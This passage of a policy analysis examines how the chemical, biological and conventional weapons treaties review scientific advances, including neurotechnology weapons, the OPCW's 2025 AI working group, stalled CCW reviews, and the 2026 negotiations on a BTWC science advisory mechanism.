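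The treaties do cover some devices that combine biology or chemistry with electronics. An implant that released a drug to make a prisoner compliant would contain a toxic chemical, and the main dispute would be over the CWC's law enforcement exemption. Optogenetics uses light to control brain cells that have been genetically modified, often with a virus that carries in a new gene. If someone used optogenetics as a weapon, the virus would be a biological agent under the BTWC, and a device designed to spread it would be prohibited equipment. The light source would be harder to classify because it acts on the altered cells, not on the virus. Researchers are also developing electrodes that contain living cells. It is uncertain whether these count as "other biological agents" under the BTWC, because nobody has had to decide.

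Mantellassi and Madziwa concede that some devices may be outside both treaties. Governments would first have to decide whether such a device is a weapon, they write, and then find a suitable forum for it. They also report the opposing view, from Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2018), that weapons aimed at people's minds could emerge in a regulatory vacuum.

The word "vacuum" accurately describes the lack of a ban on development, but it is too strong for the law as a whole. A state may build and store a device that damages the brain with radio waves without breaching any of the three treaties, and no international body has the power to inspect it. However, the laws of war limit how an army may use any device, Article 36 requires a review of new weapons, and international law prohibits torture by any means. The US Commerce Department has also asked companies for their views on controlling exports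 of brain-computer interfaces. According to UNIDIR's summary, civilian initiatives, including a UNESCO standard on neurotechnology, had not addressed military uses.

Gielas proposes to fill part of the gap with a narrow rule modelled on the blinding laser protocol, because a complete ban on military interfaces could hold back medical research. She suggests prohibiting especially risky types, such as implants, or banning the use of interfaces to control weapons directly. She slightly misstates the protocol, which covers lasers that have blinding as one of several combat functions, not only those with no other purpose. States banned blinding lasers because of what they did to the victim, but an implant that steers a drone causes the enemy no new kind of injury, and banning military implants might deprive wounded soldiers of treatment. A device designed to cause lasting brain damage from a distance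 would be a much closer parallel.

### Why "neuroweapon" is a poor legal category

Some writers call all these things neuroweapons. Mantellassi and Madziwa avoid the word because it has no clear definition and includes techniques that are not neurotechnology. They also avoid "brain hacking", which people use for everything from breaking into a connected headset to improving their own concentration.

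Calling a weapon a "neuroweapon" does not help to determine whether it is legal, because the term groups weapons by the organ they affect, while the treaties classify them mainly by how they work. The CWC covers opioid aerosols, Protocol IV covers blinding lasers, and no weapons treaty covers radio-wave devices. The term also includes headsets for flying drones, which do not affect the enemy's brain.

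A ban on neuroweapons would also have uncertain limits. Nerve gas, stun grenades and even propaganda affect the brain, and so do anaesthetics and implants that treat Parkinson's disease. Exempting harmless purposes, as the CWC does, would still leave the ban too broad, because almost anything that harms or frightens a person acts on the nervous system. Governments faced a similar choice in 1995, when the ICRC asked them to ban blinding by any means, and they agreed to a ban only once the text named lasers.

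## How the chemical and conventional weapons treaties follow science

The International Committee of the Red Cross made the scientific case against blinding lasers because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had, and still has, no scientific advisory body. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a scientific advisory board since 1998, although the treaty's member states have sometimes taken years to act on its advice.

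### The board and its working groups

Article VIII of the CWC provides for a Scientific Advisory Board. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, appoints its members after consulting governments, which may suggest names. The 25 members serve as individuals and don't represent their countries. They advise the Director-General, who can pass their advice to the Executive Council, the full conference or a single government. The board cannot inspect a plant, change the schedules or tell a state what to do.

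This arrangement keeps diplomats out of the drafting, so a government that dislikes one of the board's findings cannot remove it before publication, as it could from a text that states adopt by consensus. But the board's findings don't commit any government.

The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) gives an example of this work. Over four days in April 2025, the board heard ten outside speakers on subjects such as decontamination and the use of drones to locate hazardous chemicals. It then sent recommendations to the Director-General. One of these, on diagnosing and treating people poisoned by toxins, repeated the advice of an earlier working group. The board also asked the OPCW to keep recruiting staff who understand emerging technologies.

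The Director-General can set up a temporary working group for subjects that need more than a few days. Each group includes board members and outside specialists, and has written terms of reference and a deadline. For example, a group on chemical forensics (tracing a chemical to its source) had two years and six planned meetings.

### The AI group of 2025

In 2024 the board recommended a group on AI, and the Director-General, Fernando Arias, started it on 1 January 2025. It had only one year because the field was changing so fast. The fifteen members came from universities, industry and the armed forces. They planned three full meetings, online subgroup meetings in between, and a call every two weeks to discuss new advances. Their terms of reference listed six technical areas, from software that predicts how to make a chemical to the training of inspectors, along with broader questions about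 governance and signs of misuse.

The European Union and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted the second meeting in Shanghai, according to the OPCW. The United States and China voted on opposite sides over CNS-acting chemicals in 2021, so their shared support suggests that members find it easier to agree to study a technology than to restrict a weapon.

The group's 120-page report of March 2026 makes sixteen recommendations. Peter Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, and Hajar Mousannif, who was the group's vice-chair, summarise them all in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. Many are about how the OPCW could use AI itself, for instance to digitise and translate the declarations that states submit, or to train inspectors in simulated chemical plants. A few matter more for whether the treaty can deal with weapons that nobody has made yet.

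The group put continued monitoring first. It concluded that no single assessment with a time limit could be enough. The group itself held its last full meeting in September 2025 and published six months later, which illustrates the problem. It suggested periodic assessments by OPCW staff, meetings of experts, small focus groups of the board, or some combination of these. It also wanted the OPCW to follow automated laboratories closely and run exercises based on real uses. The recommendation is sensible, but it sets no interval between assessments, and an overstretched staff could meet it by doing very little.

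The recommendation on misuse is more specific. The OPCW would define early warning signs, such as suspicious questions to an AI system or unusual synthesis work, and hold workshops on them with experts from member states. It would also keep an inventory of companies that sell software for planning chemical synthesis and first approach those that don't verify their customers. But the OPCW has no authority over software companies. The companies and national authorities would have to look for the warning signs themselves, and many member states still lack the laws to make a company cooperate.

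The group also proposed using AI to map chemical threats that the schedules omit, including unlisted precursors that could be used to make them. Models could predict an unknown chemical's toxicity and its spectrum, the pattern that a laboratory instrument records. These predictions could help inspectors a great deal, because a laboratory identifies a chemical most easily by comparing it with a reference.

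A map of plausible nerve agents might have helped the board assess claims about Novichok agents before somebody used one in Salisbury in 2018. In its report to the 2013 review conference, the board mentioned published claims about these agents but wrote that it had too little information to comment on whether they existed. Such a map would also be a catalogue of candidate weapons, so the OPCW would have to protect it at least as carefully as it protects companies' trade secrets.

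None of the group's sixteen recommendations, as Hotchkiss and Mousannif summarise them, is for members to change a rule. The group did not propose lowering the thresholds for declaring chemical plants or requiring cloud laboratories to declare their work, although its findings on automated synthesis give reasons to consider both. Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain that the group took a purely scientific and technical view and left political considerations to the Director-General and the member states.

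A good argument for this restraint is that scientists who told governments what inspectors should be allowed to see would soon be accused of taking sides, and the board's findings on chemistry might then lose credibility too. But the restraint also means that a gap the scientists have found stays open until a government decides to take it up.

### From advice to decisions

The board and the Director-General consider a working group's findings. The Director-General can then have the OPCW's staff carry out much of the advice, and the staff had started work on AI before the group finished. In June 2025, they and the Chinese government held a workshop in Shanghai for 39 participants from 28 countries, according to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025). The staff promised to run AI training every year and to add a session on AI to their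 annual meetings with the chemical industry. They were also funding four research projects on identifying chemicals and tracing their origin.

The staff were examining whether AI could help review draft legislation. This was one of their smaller plans, but it may be the most useful, because it would help the many members that have not yet passed all the laws they need.

The staff described the AI group's work as a foundation for members to consider "the decisions that need to be made". Such decisions are needed to change what a plant must declare or to give inspectors access to a new kind of site, but not for training or research. In April 2025 the board recommended holding a workshop before the next review conference, due in 2028, to give members a scientific basis for discussing the schedules and the declaration thresholds.

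Article VIII requires review conferences to take scientific and technological developments into account, and the board writes a long report for each one. In its report for the 2023 conference, the board warned that devices for spreading riot control agents increasingly resembled military equipment. Members met in The Hague that May but could not agree on a final document, largely because of disputes involving Syria and Russia. The 2018 conference had also ended without an agreed document, so members gave no joint response to the board's most important report for two review cycles in a row.

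A review conference is meant to establish what all the members think about the state of the treaty. They could have put a text to a vote, but a document adopted over the objections of several major powers would not have done that.

The scientific work continued despite the failure in 2023. The board kept meeting, and the Director-General did not need the conference's permission to set up the AI group. But members lost the occasion on which they would have had to state jointly and publicly which of the board's warnings they accepted.

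Incapacitating chemicals are the clearest case of delay. Before the 2013 review conference, the board had cautioned against calling them "non-lethal", because the effect of any chemical depends on the dose. The conference did not settle their status, and members adopted their understanding on aerosols only in December 2021, nineteen years after the Moscow siege.

More science would probably not have shortened the process much, because Russia's main objections were about definitions and voting powers, which no experiment could have settled. But the board's advice did give the sponsors a justification that was hard to dismiss as one country's opinion. In April 2025 the board recommended another workshop on the science of CNS-acting chemicals, which could help address the darts and injections that the 2021 decision left out.

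CWC members can also act quickly. In November 2019, about twenty months after the Salisbury attack, they agreed to add Novichok agents to the schedules, with Russia's support. They moved faster in this case because somebody had used the weapon on the territory of a member with the means to investigate and a strong interest in a response. An advisory board is supposed to let states act before a weapon is used, and the CWC's record on this is not very encouraging.

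### How science reaches the CCW

In 2016 CCW members acknowledged the "key role" of their convention in monitoring new weapons and related science. The ICRC (2016) went further and said that the convention's success is measured by its ability to adapt. Neither statement made anyone responsible for the monitoring.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set up a group of governmental experts when they all agree that a subject deserves one, as they did for autonomous weapons. The United Nations record of the 2016 conference shows that this group was open to every member, had ten days of meetings and would hold its first session in April only if the money was in place by 1 March. Under its later mandate, which the CCW (2025) restates, the group was to bring in "expertise on legal, military and technological aspects".

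The word "experts" is a little misleading, because the group's members are governments, which adopt its report by consensus. Engineers and lawyers address the group and sit on some delegations. When, in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable, they acted within the group's rules. An independent board could have published its view on whether engineers can test a weapon's reliability, and the diplomats could not have deleted it, though they could have ignored it.

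Having governments examine autonomous weapons in the CCW has some advantages. These weapons raise questions of military practice and law that scientists cannot answer alone, and a description that the main military powers have accepted is more useful in a negotiation than a better one written by academics. But a group of this kind can examine only what its members have already agreed to examine. Nobody in the CCW is responsible for noticing if a device that disorients people with radio waves becomes practical.

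Several proposals would have changed this. The 2016 conference added to the next year's agenda an informal discussion of how the convention might address developments in science and technology. The United Nations report of the 2017 meeting lists eleven states that took part, including the United States, India and France, but not Russia or China. The only other participant was Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews.

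In Article 36's *Science and technology statement at the UN CCW Meeting* (2017), its representative, Richard Moyes, proposed that members keep science and technology on the agenda and hold an informal meeting in 2018. The meeting could survey the relevant technologies, such as microwave weapons that cause severe pain and firearms without metal parts, and discuss how a periodic review would work. He said that regular scientific review had been a concern in chemical and biological arms control for many years.

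Members chose a weaker measure, adding an item called "Emerging Issues" to the agenda of their next meeting and inviting governments to send papers at least six weeks ahead. They set aside time for science again in 2018, according to Article 36's *CCW statement* (2018). In a paper for the 2021 review conference, the ICRC made recommendations on reviewing science and technology. None of this has led to a standing review.

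A technology reaches the agenda only if a government already knows about it and wants to raise it. States developing a new weapon know the most about it but have the least reason to share that information. Small states might be willing to ask questions, but few can pay specialists to follow acoustics, lasers and neurotechnology. A board would help these states the most, which may partly explain why the larger military powers have been slow to create one.

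### The review that members missed in 2026

Even without a board, CCW members can review the convention and its protocols at a conference every five years. In September 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told a preparatory meeting that the November conference would be a critical opportunity to assess how well the convention and protocols were working, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026).

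Members had already struggled to find someone to run it. It was the non-aligned states' turn to propose a candidate, but they could not, and Switzerland's ambassador was nominated only in June. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) describes the shortage of candidates as unsurprising, because some states had used procedural arguments to prevent real debate at earlier meetings.

A dispute over who could speak stopped the review. At the September meeting, Russia complained that observers had been making "accusatory, politicized statements" against members. It argued that the rules of procedure give non-governmental and regional organisations no automatic right to speak. Russia let them take part in that meeting if they kept to their specialities and accused nobody, but said this set no precedent for November.

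When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union, and the members could not adopt an agenda. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that six hours of consultations that day did not resolve the problem. Delegates then spent much of the week in closed informal sessions, working mostly on the mandate on autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Anews reports that Nakamitsu said afterwards she was disappointed that procedural disagreements had prevented a review of the convention's implementation.

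Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its conduct in Ukraine. Russia may also be right about the wording of the rules, and other states could presumably have accepted some limit on what observers say. Whatever its motive, Russia's position harms scientific advice in particular. The treaty has no scientists of its own, so outside organisations supply much of the technical knowledge, and in 2017 one of them was the only non-government speaker in the discussion of science.

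It is easy to exaggerate what the members missed, because the 2016 review was thin. For many articles, its final document merely notes that the provision exists. But members condemned the use of incendiary weapons against civilians and recorded no confirmed use of blinding laser weapons. By repeating such statements every five years, governments show other countries' armies that they are still watching. A review is also the natural place to ask whether the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers still fits the lasers now on sale.

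Years earlier, SIPRI had found that the convention once responded well to changes in weapons technology, but that states had exploited the practice of consensus until many discussions were deadlocked. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, went further after the November conference. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he argued that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the convention. That may be right for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it is less clear for scientific review, because a forum without Russia and the United States would get little information about the weapons they are developing.

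### How far national weapon reviews fill the gap

The CCW has no board and no working review, so it relies on states to check their own weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. In principle, this check comes early enough to matter because, as CCW members recalled in 2016, it applies to the study and development of a weapon as well as its purchase. Military lawyers can also see classified test results that no international board would get.

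More than 170 states have joined the protocol and so have a duty to review new weapons, but public estimates usually put the number with a standing review procedure at about twenty or fewer. The true number may be higher, since a state can review weapons without announcing it. A country that buys only a few rifles from an ally may also see little need for a permanent procedure. Membership in the protocol doesn't reliably show which states conduct reviews. The United States has never joined but has reviewed new weapons since 1974.

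Which states are missing matters more than these numbers. A handful of countries develop most new military technology, so thorough reviews in those countries would cover many of the weapons that others later buy. But a state that buys a weapon cannot rely on the seller's review alone, because the buyer may have accepted different treaties and may plan to use the weapon in a different place.

Reviews would also have limits even if more states carried them out. The lawyers work for the government that wants the weapon, and their conclusions are usually secret. They ask whether a weapon would break existing law, so they can reject a device that no army could use lawfully but cannot create a rule for one that the law barely addresses. The US Army's blinding laser of the 1990s got as far as a first order, although the United States had been reviewing its weapons for two decades.

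A legal review assesses a weapon as it was when tested, but some weapons later learn or receive new software. An update may change which objects a drone recognises as targets, and states have not agreed on how large a change requires a new review.

CCW members could make a modest improvement without a new treaty by using the annual reports they already file on their compliance with the convention, which 57 of them submitted for the 2017 meeting. They could state whether they review new weapons, who does it and what triggers a second review, without disclosing anything about a particular weapon. This would at least replace the estimates with a proper count and give small states an example to copy.

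## Why the biological weapons treaty has struggled to review science

The BTWC has no scientific board like the CWC's, although its members had a duty to follow scientific developments long before the CWC existed. Under Article XII, a review conference must take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". Members have organised these reviews in several ways since 1980 but have rarely agreed on what a new field of research means for the treaty. Since 2022 they have been negotiating a permanent science body, and by August 2026 they had provisionally agreed on most of the text.

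### Papers, annual meetings and two days a year

In 1980 the review of science consisted mainly of a paper by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, the three governments that keep the treaty's official records. They wrote that genetic engineering was unlikely to give armies much reason to replace the natural agents they already knew. The Soviet Union had good reason to think otherwise, because it was secretly trying to engineer more dangerous germs at the time.

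Later conferences received similar papers from individual members and the treaty's secretariat. Delegates had about three weeks to go through the whole treaty, and they had no group of scientists to question. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) traces calls for a more systematic review back to a statement by Argentina at the 1980 conference.

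Starting in 2003, members met every year, but they gave each year its own subject, such as codes of conduct for scientists in 2005 and laboratory safety and security in 2008, and did not set aside a year for a general review of science. The annual meetings were also meant to promote common understanding, and only the review conferences could make important decisions.

From 2012 to 2015, science was a standing agenda item. It shared a five-day expert meeting each summer with three other subjects, and the 2011 review conference had already fixed the scientific topic for each year. The topics were tools such as DNA sequencing and synthesis, then disease detection, then how germs and toxins cause harm, and finally production and delivery.

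Under their mandate (United Nations, 2019), the expert meetings of 2018 to 2020 included a separate two-day session on science each year. The first session focused on genome editing, and the pandemic delayed the 2020 session until 2021.

Revill and colleagues cite many faults that the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, had found in such meetings. Members set topics up to five years ahead, so they could not respond quickly to a new discovery. Too much of the input came from non-specialists. The outside scientists who attended described their research but struggled to explain what it meant for the treaty, and much of what they said at informal events never reached the official record.

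### What became of neuroscience

Brain research is an example of how these arrangements worked in practice. Papers submitted to the members raised the subject in 2011, 2012 and 2016. The main issue for the BTWC is the possible misuse of bioregulators such as orexin.

Members could have said whether a harmful dose of a bioregulator counts as a toxin, which the treaty's text leaves to interpretation. They could also have asked what governments should disclose about brain research in military laboratories, or whether better ways of getting drugs into the brain had removed a practical obstacle to weapons that act on the brain.

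The treaty's member states never agreed on answers to the questions raised by neuroscience. The declarations of the review conferences do not mention the field and cover it only through general wording about the life sciences. The 2011 conference did not include it among the four topics it chose for the following years, although the 2014 topic included toxicology and could have covered neuroscience too. The 2016 papers went to a review conference that could not agree on a programme of work for the next few years.

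Members noticed neuroscience at least three times in five years, but nobody had the job of taking the subject from one meeting to the next, working out its implications and putting a question to governments.

Governments did not clarify the status of bioregulators or ask for additional information about the research. They may have seen no need for a special statement, since the ban covers toxins of any origin. That would be a reasonable view of the ban, but it doesn't explain either omission.

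### The missing organisation and the collapse of 2001

The BTWC's drafters created no organisation in 1972. Members set up a secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, only in 2006. It started with three staff, and a fourth post is funded until 2027. The staff organise the meetings and collect the declarations, and they cannot also follow all of biology. Money is also short. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) suggests offering payment plans to members that have not paid their dues for three years or more.

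The treaty's members nearly created an organisation in 2001. In 1994 they had set up a group to negotiate a binding protocol, which would have provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and a body with technical staff to carry them out. By 2001 the negotiators had a long draft full of disputed passages and a shorter compromise by the chairman. Some non-aligned states had objected to how he put the compromise together, according to CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings.

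That July, the United States rejected the whole approach, arguing that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. When it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate that December, the review conference adjourned for a year. Members could still agree to hold annual meetings, which began in 2003.

The American objections to the protocol were about inspection, and a science board does not need access to laboratories. But the CWC's board was set up together with an organisation, a budget and staff. Because the protocol collapsed, BTWC members now have to create each of these separately, with every member's consent.

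### Consensus and the growth of biology

The need for consensus probably explains more of the failure than money does. A majority vote could probably have created some kind of science body years ago, because support for one is broad. Revill and colleagues surveyed all 183 members at the time, and 39 of the 42 that replied wanted a systematic review. The sample is small and governments chose whether to take part, but 18 of the replies came from non-aligned and other states, so support was not limited to Western states. Russia, Iran and the United States had all submitted papers on review mechanisms during the previous decade.

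The rule can also stop more modest work. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the 2016 conference failed to agree on a work programme and passed the task to the next annual meeting, which adopted the programme for 2018 to 2020. In 2022, members could not agree on their usual article-by-article review of the treaty. GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva, attributes this to a dispute over how to reflect recent allegations about biological weapons research.

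The speed and breadth of biology are a weaker explanation for the treaty's difficulty in reviewing science, although the field has grown. Revill and colleagues counted 298 institutions that published biotechnology research in 1990 and 3,993 in 2018, while the number of countries involved rose from 31 to 113. No delegation can follow all of that research, and work on toxins, computing and the brain adds to it.

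But members had no effective review even when the field was small. By the same count, 492 publications on biotechnology appeared in 1990, fewer than ten a week, which a few specialists could have read. The growth of biology did not prevent members from creating a standing body, though it makes one more necessary and makes fixing topics five years ahead a worse idea.

### The link with access to technology

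Article X gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some developing countries say that other members neglect this promise and use export controls to deny them technology. Exporting countries answer that they must be free to refuse a sale that could contribute to a weapon.

Science advice affects this dispute because an expert finding that a technique is dangerous could become a reason to refuse an export licence. Countries that expect refusals therefore want the experts to report on benefits as well as risks, and want something in return for agreeing to the advisory body. In 2022 the review conference promised two mechanisms in consecutive paragraphs, one for cooperation and one for science. Delegates have since reordered passages in the draft decisions so that the two mirror each other.

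The demand is fair in principle, because Article X is as much a part of the treaty as the ban. A science body with experts from poorer countries would also be more useful, since disease and laboratories exist everywhere. But the dispute over exports is decades old, and no scientific finding can settle it. If the two subjects are negotiated together, a government that accepts all the text on the science body can still delay its creation over a sanctions clause.

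Each of these causes made the others worse, but the need for consensus and the link with technology matter most today. Members have already accepted in principle that they should pay for a science body and more staff. Every government must still agree to this and the rest of the package at the same time.

### Who should sit on a science body

Governments disagreed for years about who should take part in reviewing the science. At a meeting described in InterAcademy Partnership (2016), participants considered a Russian proposal for a Scientific Advisory Committee and an American paper on the features of an effective review. Revill and colleagues later grouped the options into a limited model, an open model and a hybrid.

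In the limited model, a small number of experts review the science, much as the OPCW's board does. They can go into technical detail and write a report in a reasonable time. But many governments would have no expert on such a body and might distrust its findings. In the open model, every member can send someone, which makes the result more widely acceptable but risks repeating the problems of the old expert meetings. In the 2021 survey, 23 governments preferred limited participation and 12 preferred an open body.

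The hybrid is a compromise that combines an open body with a small committee, and members have based their draft on it. It costs more and adds a stage at which governments can slow the work down. The International Science Council (2025) also recommends a dedicated body, which it says should scan continuously for new developments and have clearly defined functions.

### The proposed mechanism

The draft of October 2025 describes the mechanism in detail, and the working group changed parts of it in 2026. Under the draft, the mechanism could only advise, not make policy decisions.

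Every member could nominate one expert to the Review Group, which would meet for four days a year. The group would make a broad assessment of the benefits and dangers of the topics before it. Members without an expert in the group could send an observer and submit written views.

A Reporting Committee of up to 25 people would do the more detailed work in two three-day meetings. Governments would nominate candidates from universities, companies, defence organisations and elsewhere, and the review conference would appoint the members, who would serve as individuals. In February 2026 delegates agreed to fund the committee from treaty members' regular contributions, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), so experts would not need a donor to take part.

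Together the two bodies would meet for ten days a year, five times as long as the science sessions of 2018 to 2020. The secretariat would need more staff to support them, and the 2025 draft proposed an increase from four to seven. Delegates have since left the number blank until they know what the new bodies will do.

Temporary working groups of up to 15 people, including outside specialists, would study narrow subjects in depth. Under the 2025 draft, the mechanism's chairperson would propose each group to the members, and it would go ahead unless a government objected within a set time. Delegates later agreed on 60 days' notice before a group meets, which the group's members could shorten in urgent cases.

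Under the 2025 draft, both standing bodies adopt their reports by consensus, but the reports must include differing and minority views. This is sensible if the chairperson applies it generously. At an event that UNIDIR helped to organise in August 2026, people with experience of other advisory bodies said that openly recording dissent can be more useful than an agreed text. For example, a government learns more from reading that most of the committee expects a technique to work within five years, and why three members doubt it, than from a sentence that all 25 members could accept.

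In August 2026 the working group agreed that the mechanism's Review Group would report to members every year and that each review conference would receive a compilation of the previous five years' reports. Members could then learn of a new technique within about a year. But the Reporting Committee's findings would first pass through the open Review Group, and if the experts there took instructions from their governments, they could delay or weaken a finding that a government disliked.

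The 2025 draft would also require each review conference to renew the science mechanism's mandate. If a conference failed to agree, as in 2016, the mechanism could lapse for reasons unrelated to its work. In February 2026 delegates were still divided between this arrangement and one in which the mechanism would continue until a conference decided to end it. Under consensus, a single government could close the mechanism by blocking its renewal in the first arrangement, or keep it open by blocking a decision to end it in the second.

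### A trial run in Trieste

Scientists tested the hybrid design before governments had agreed on it. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the two-stage trial. In November 2023, participants in an online meeting acted as the open body and narrowed the questions. In February 2024, 38 people from 32 countries acted as the smaller committee, meeting for two days in Trieste, Italy, with 20 observers online.

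The meeting was about what AI means for the treaty. After three briefings, the participants split into two groups and discussed how AI could help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security. An Iranian scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran and an American from a US national laboratory both had official roles, which suggests that experts can work together on a sensitive topic even when their governments are at odds.

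The participants singled out the use of AI to design proteins as immediately relevant to the BTWC, because the same tools that design medicines might produce new toxins. They thought a temporary group of virologists, biochemists and AI specialists should study it further. They also suggested a short guide for diplomats explaining the different kinds of AI tools, what data and skills each one needs, and what it takes to turn a digital design into a physical substance. They had not heard of any concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

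This was useful work for two days, and more focused than most of the official meetings' output. The guide alone would help the many delegations that have no scientist.

The trial was much easier than a real review would be. The organisers chose the participants, the discussions were confidential, and the report made no recommendations. The participants endorsed it only informally. Nobody had to decide which governments' candidates to leave out, or defend a finding that a powerful member rejected.

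The trial also shows why a single study is not enough. The AI-designed phages of 2025 soon made what the report had said about viruses out of date. The participants had warned that some of the limits they described might not last, and they wanted a continuous review of AI in biology. A body that reported every year could have corrected its assessment at the next meeting.

### From the 2024 breakdown to August 2026

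The 2022 conference gave the working group seven subjects, including science, cooperation, verification, national laws and help for countries under attack. The group could meet for fifteen days a year until the end of 2026, but the conference urged it to finish by the end of 2025. The group's report would then go to the next review conference, or to a special conference if members wanted to act sooner.

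The group's best chance of finishing early was its session of 2 to 13 December 2024, which ended without agreement on the two mechanisms. After that, a special conference in 2025 was no longer realistic. An article on Longterm Wiki calls the outcome regrettable and warns that advances in bioengineering are meanwhile removing obstacles to biological weapons.

The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, then worked towards a single report covering everything. In his drafts, green text has provisional agreement in a formal session, yellow text has agreement only in informal talks, and the rest is open. CBW Events reported that about half the draft was green in December 2025 and about 70% in February 2026. By the end of the August session, 93.5% was green or yellow.

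That figure makes the group look closer to success than it may be. It is based on word count, and governments care most about the passages left until last. Green text is also provisional, so if members don't accept the whole report, none of them is bound by any part of it. Yellow text is weaker still. On the first day in August, delegations refused to confirm some paragraphs they had accepted in private, and Meyer asked what the point was of sending people to informal talks.

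In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix credit much of the August progress to smaller groups that met in private. They write that the science mechanism was one of the areas that advanced, while transfer controls remained deeply contested.

### Who disagrees, and why

Most delegations support the general direction of the report. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two that had objected in recent sessions, but the United States also opposed several passages in August.

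States disagreed over which body should consider the annual reports proposed in the science text. In the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, a transcript of the session on 18 August, Russia argued that the reports should go to the review conference because Article XII makes it responsible for considering new science. Cuba opposed giving the task to the annual meeting of members, and Iran wanted everything to pass through the Review Group first.

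Britain replied that saving up five annual reports for a conference "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". Panama said that members could not wait five years to hear about fast-moving research. France, Germany, Singapore and others also wanted yearly reporting. Their practical case is much stronger than Russia's. Russia is right that Article XII gives the review conference the duty to review science, but the article does not prevent members from reading about science between conferences. The compromise reached the next day, which combined annual reports with a five-year compilation, gave each side most of what it had asked for.

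The treaty's members have not agreed on what the annual meeting may do. Some governments want it to oversee the mechanism and make decisions between review conferences, while others want to limit its powers. If the meeting cannot act, a problem that a review conference leaves unresolved could stop the science body for five years. Meyer set this question aside in August, along with the role of consensus in the new bodies.

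States also disagreed about conflicts of interest. The draft asked experts to declare activities that might affect, or appear to affect, their impartiality. Canada pointed out that scientists do this routinely. Russia said it had no such national practice, that the government nominating an expert should be responsible, and that opponents could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. Cuba doubted that anybody could check the declarations, and Meyer himself wondered what would happen to someone who lied.

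The biologists who know most about a new technique often have money or a career invested in it. Australia gave the best answer to this problem, arguing that declaring conflicts of interest encourages good practice even if nobody can enforce it, and that many conflicts can be managed without removing the expert. India suggested encouraging declarations without requiring them. That might win consensus, but the experts with the most to hide would be the least likely to declare their interests.

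The United States was the only country to oppose references to balanced representation of regions and of men and women, and it did not explain its position in the session. Niger, supported by many delegations, had wanted firmer wording on geography that would guarantee an actual result. Regional balance matters because the body depends on worldwide trust, and governments without anyone on the committee will be quicker to dismiss its reports.

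Russia repeatedly refused to agree to paragraphs on the science mechanism until others accepted a paragraph elsewhere in the report. Meyer protested that this was delaying text to which nobody had raised a substantive objection. Other governments bargain in the same way, because when decisions require consensus, this is often the only way to get a concession. The percentage of agreed text is therefore a poor guide to how close the members are to agreement.

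The remaining disputes are about the parts of the package that the science body is tied to. Members disagree about sanctions and refused exports, for the same reasons they have for decades. They also disagree about who may pay into a fund for cooperation. In August, the United States objected to donors that are not members of the treaty, while the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not. India noted that the fund was originally going to rely on compulsory contributions, so developing countries had already made a concession.

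### The last session

The group's tenth and final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva, according to UNODA, and takes up the last five of its 60 working days. The annual meeting of members follows from 14 to 16 December and is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which would have to approve whatever the group recommends.

Meyer has said that the group may need to find a way for the 2027 conference to put parts of the report into effect at once. Otherwise members might spend the following years on further preparation and not start the new bodies until the 2032 conference. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) describes one such problem with the science mechanism. Under one plan, the mechanism's chairperson would draw up the list of committee members for the conference to approve, but the mechanism would not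 have a chairperson until the conference had created it. A special arrangement for the first appointments would solve this.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic. But he warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and that members would not repeat the work. His warning may have been partly a negotiating tactic. Still, governments seem unlikely to pay for another four years of talks on the same subjects.

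Richard Guthrie, who writes CBW Events' reports, says individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. He suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, where science advice could fit if it helped to investigate alleged attacks. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance two mechanisms. But it bans only the use of weapons, and the most valuable advice would concern research done long before that. Countries that want more access to technology would also have little reason to cooperate in a forum chosen to avoid the subject.

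### Whether the new body would have caught neuroscience

If the proposed mechanism had existed in 2011, it would probably have handled brain research better than the treaty's members did. The Reporting Committee could have reviewed that year's papers, and a temporary group of neuroscientists and toxicologists could have examined which bioregulators might be used as weapons and what made that difficult. Each annual report could have covered new advances in research on orexin or drug delivery. By 2016, governments would have had five years of assessments instead of a few separate papers.

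A review of neuroscience might still never have started. The review conference would choose the broad themes, and some members want the text to require consensus for that choice. In 2011 the conference chose four topics by consensus and left neuroscience out. Under the 2025 draft, a single objection could also block a temporary group. Several countries fund brain research in which the military takes part, and one of them might have preferred that specialists not discuss it.

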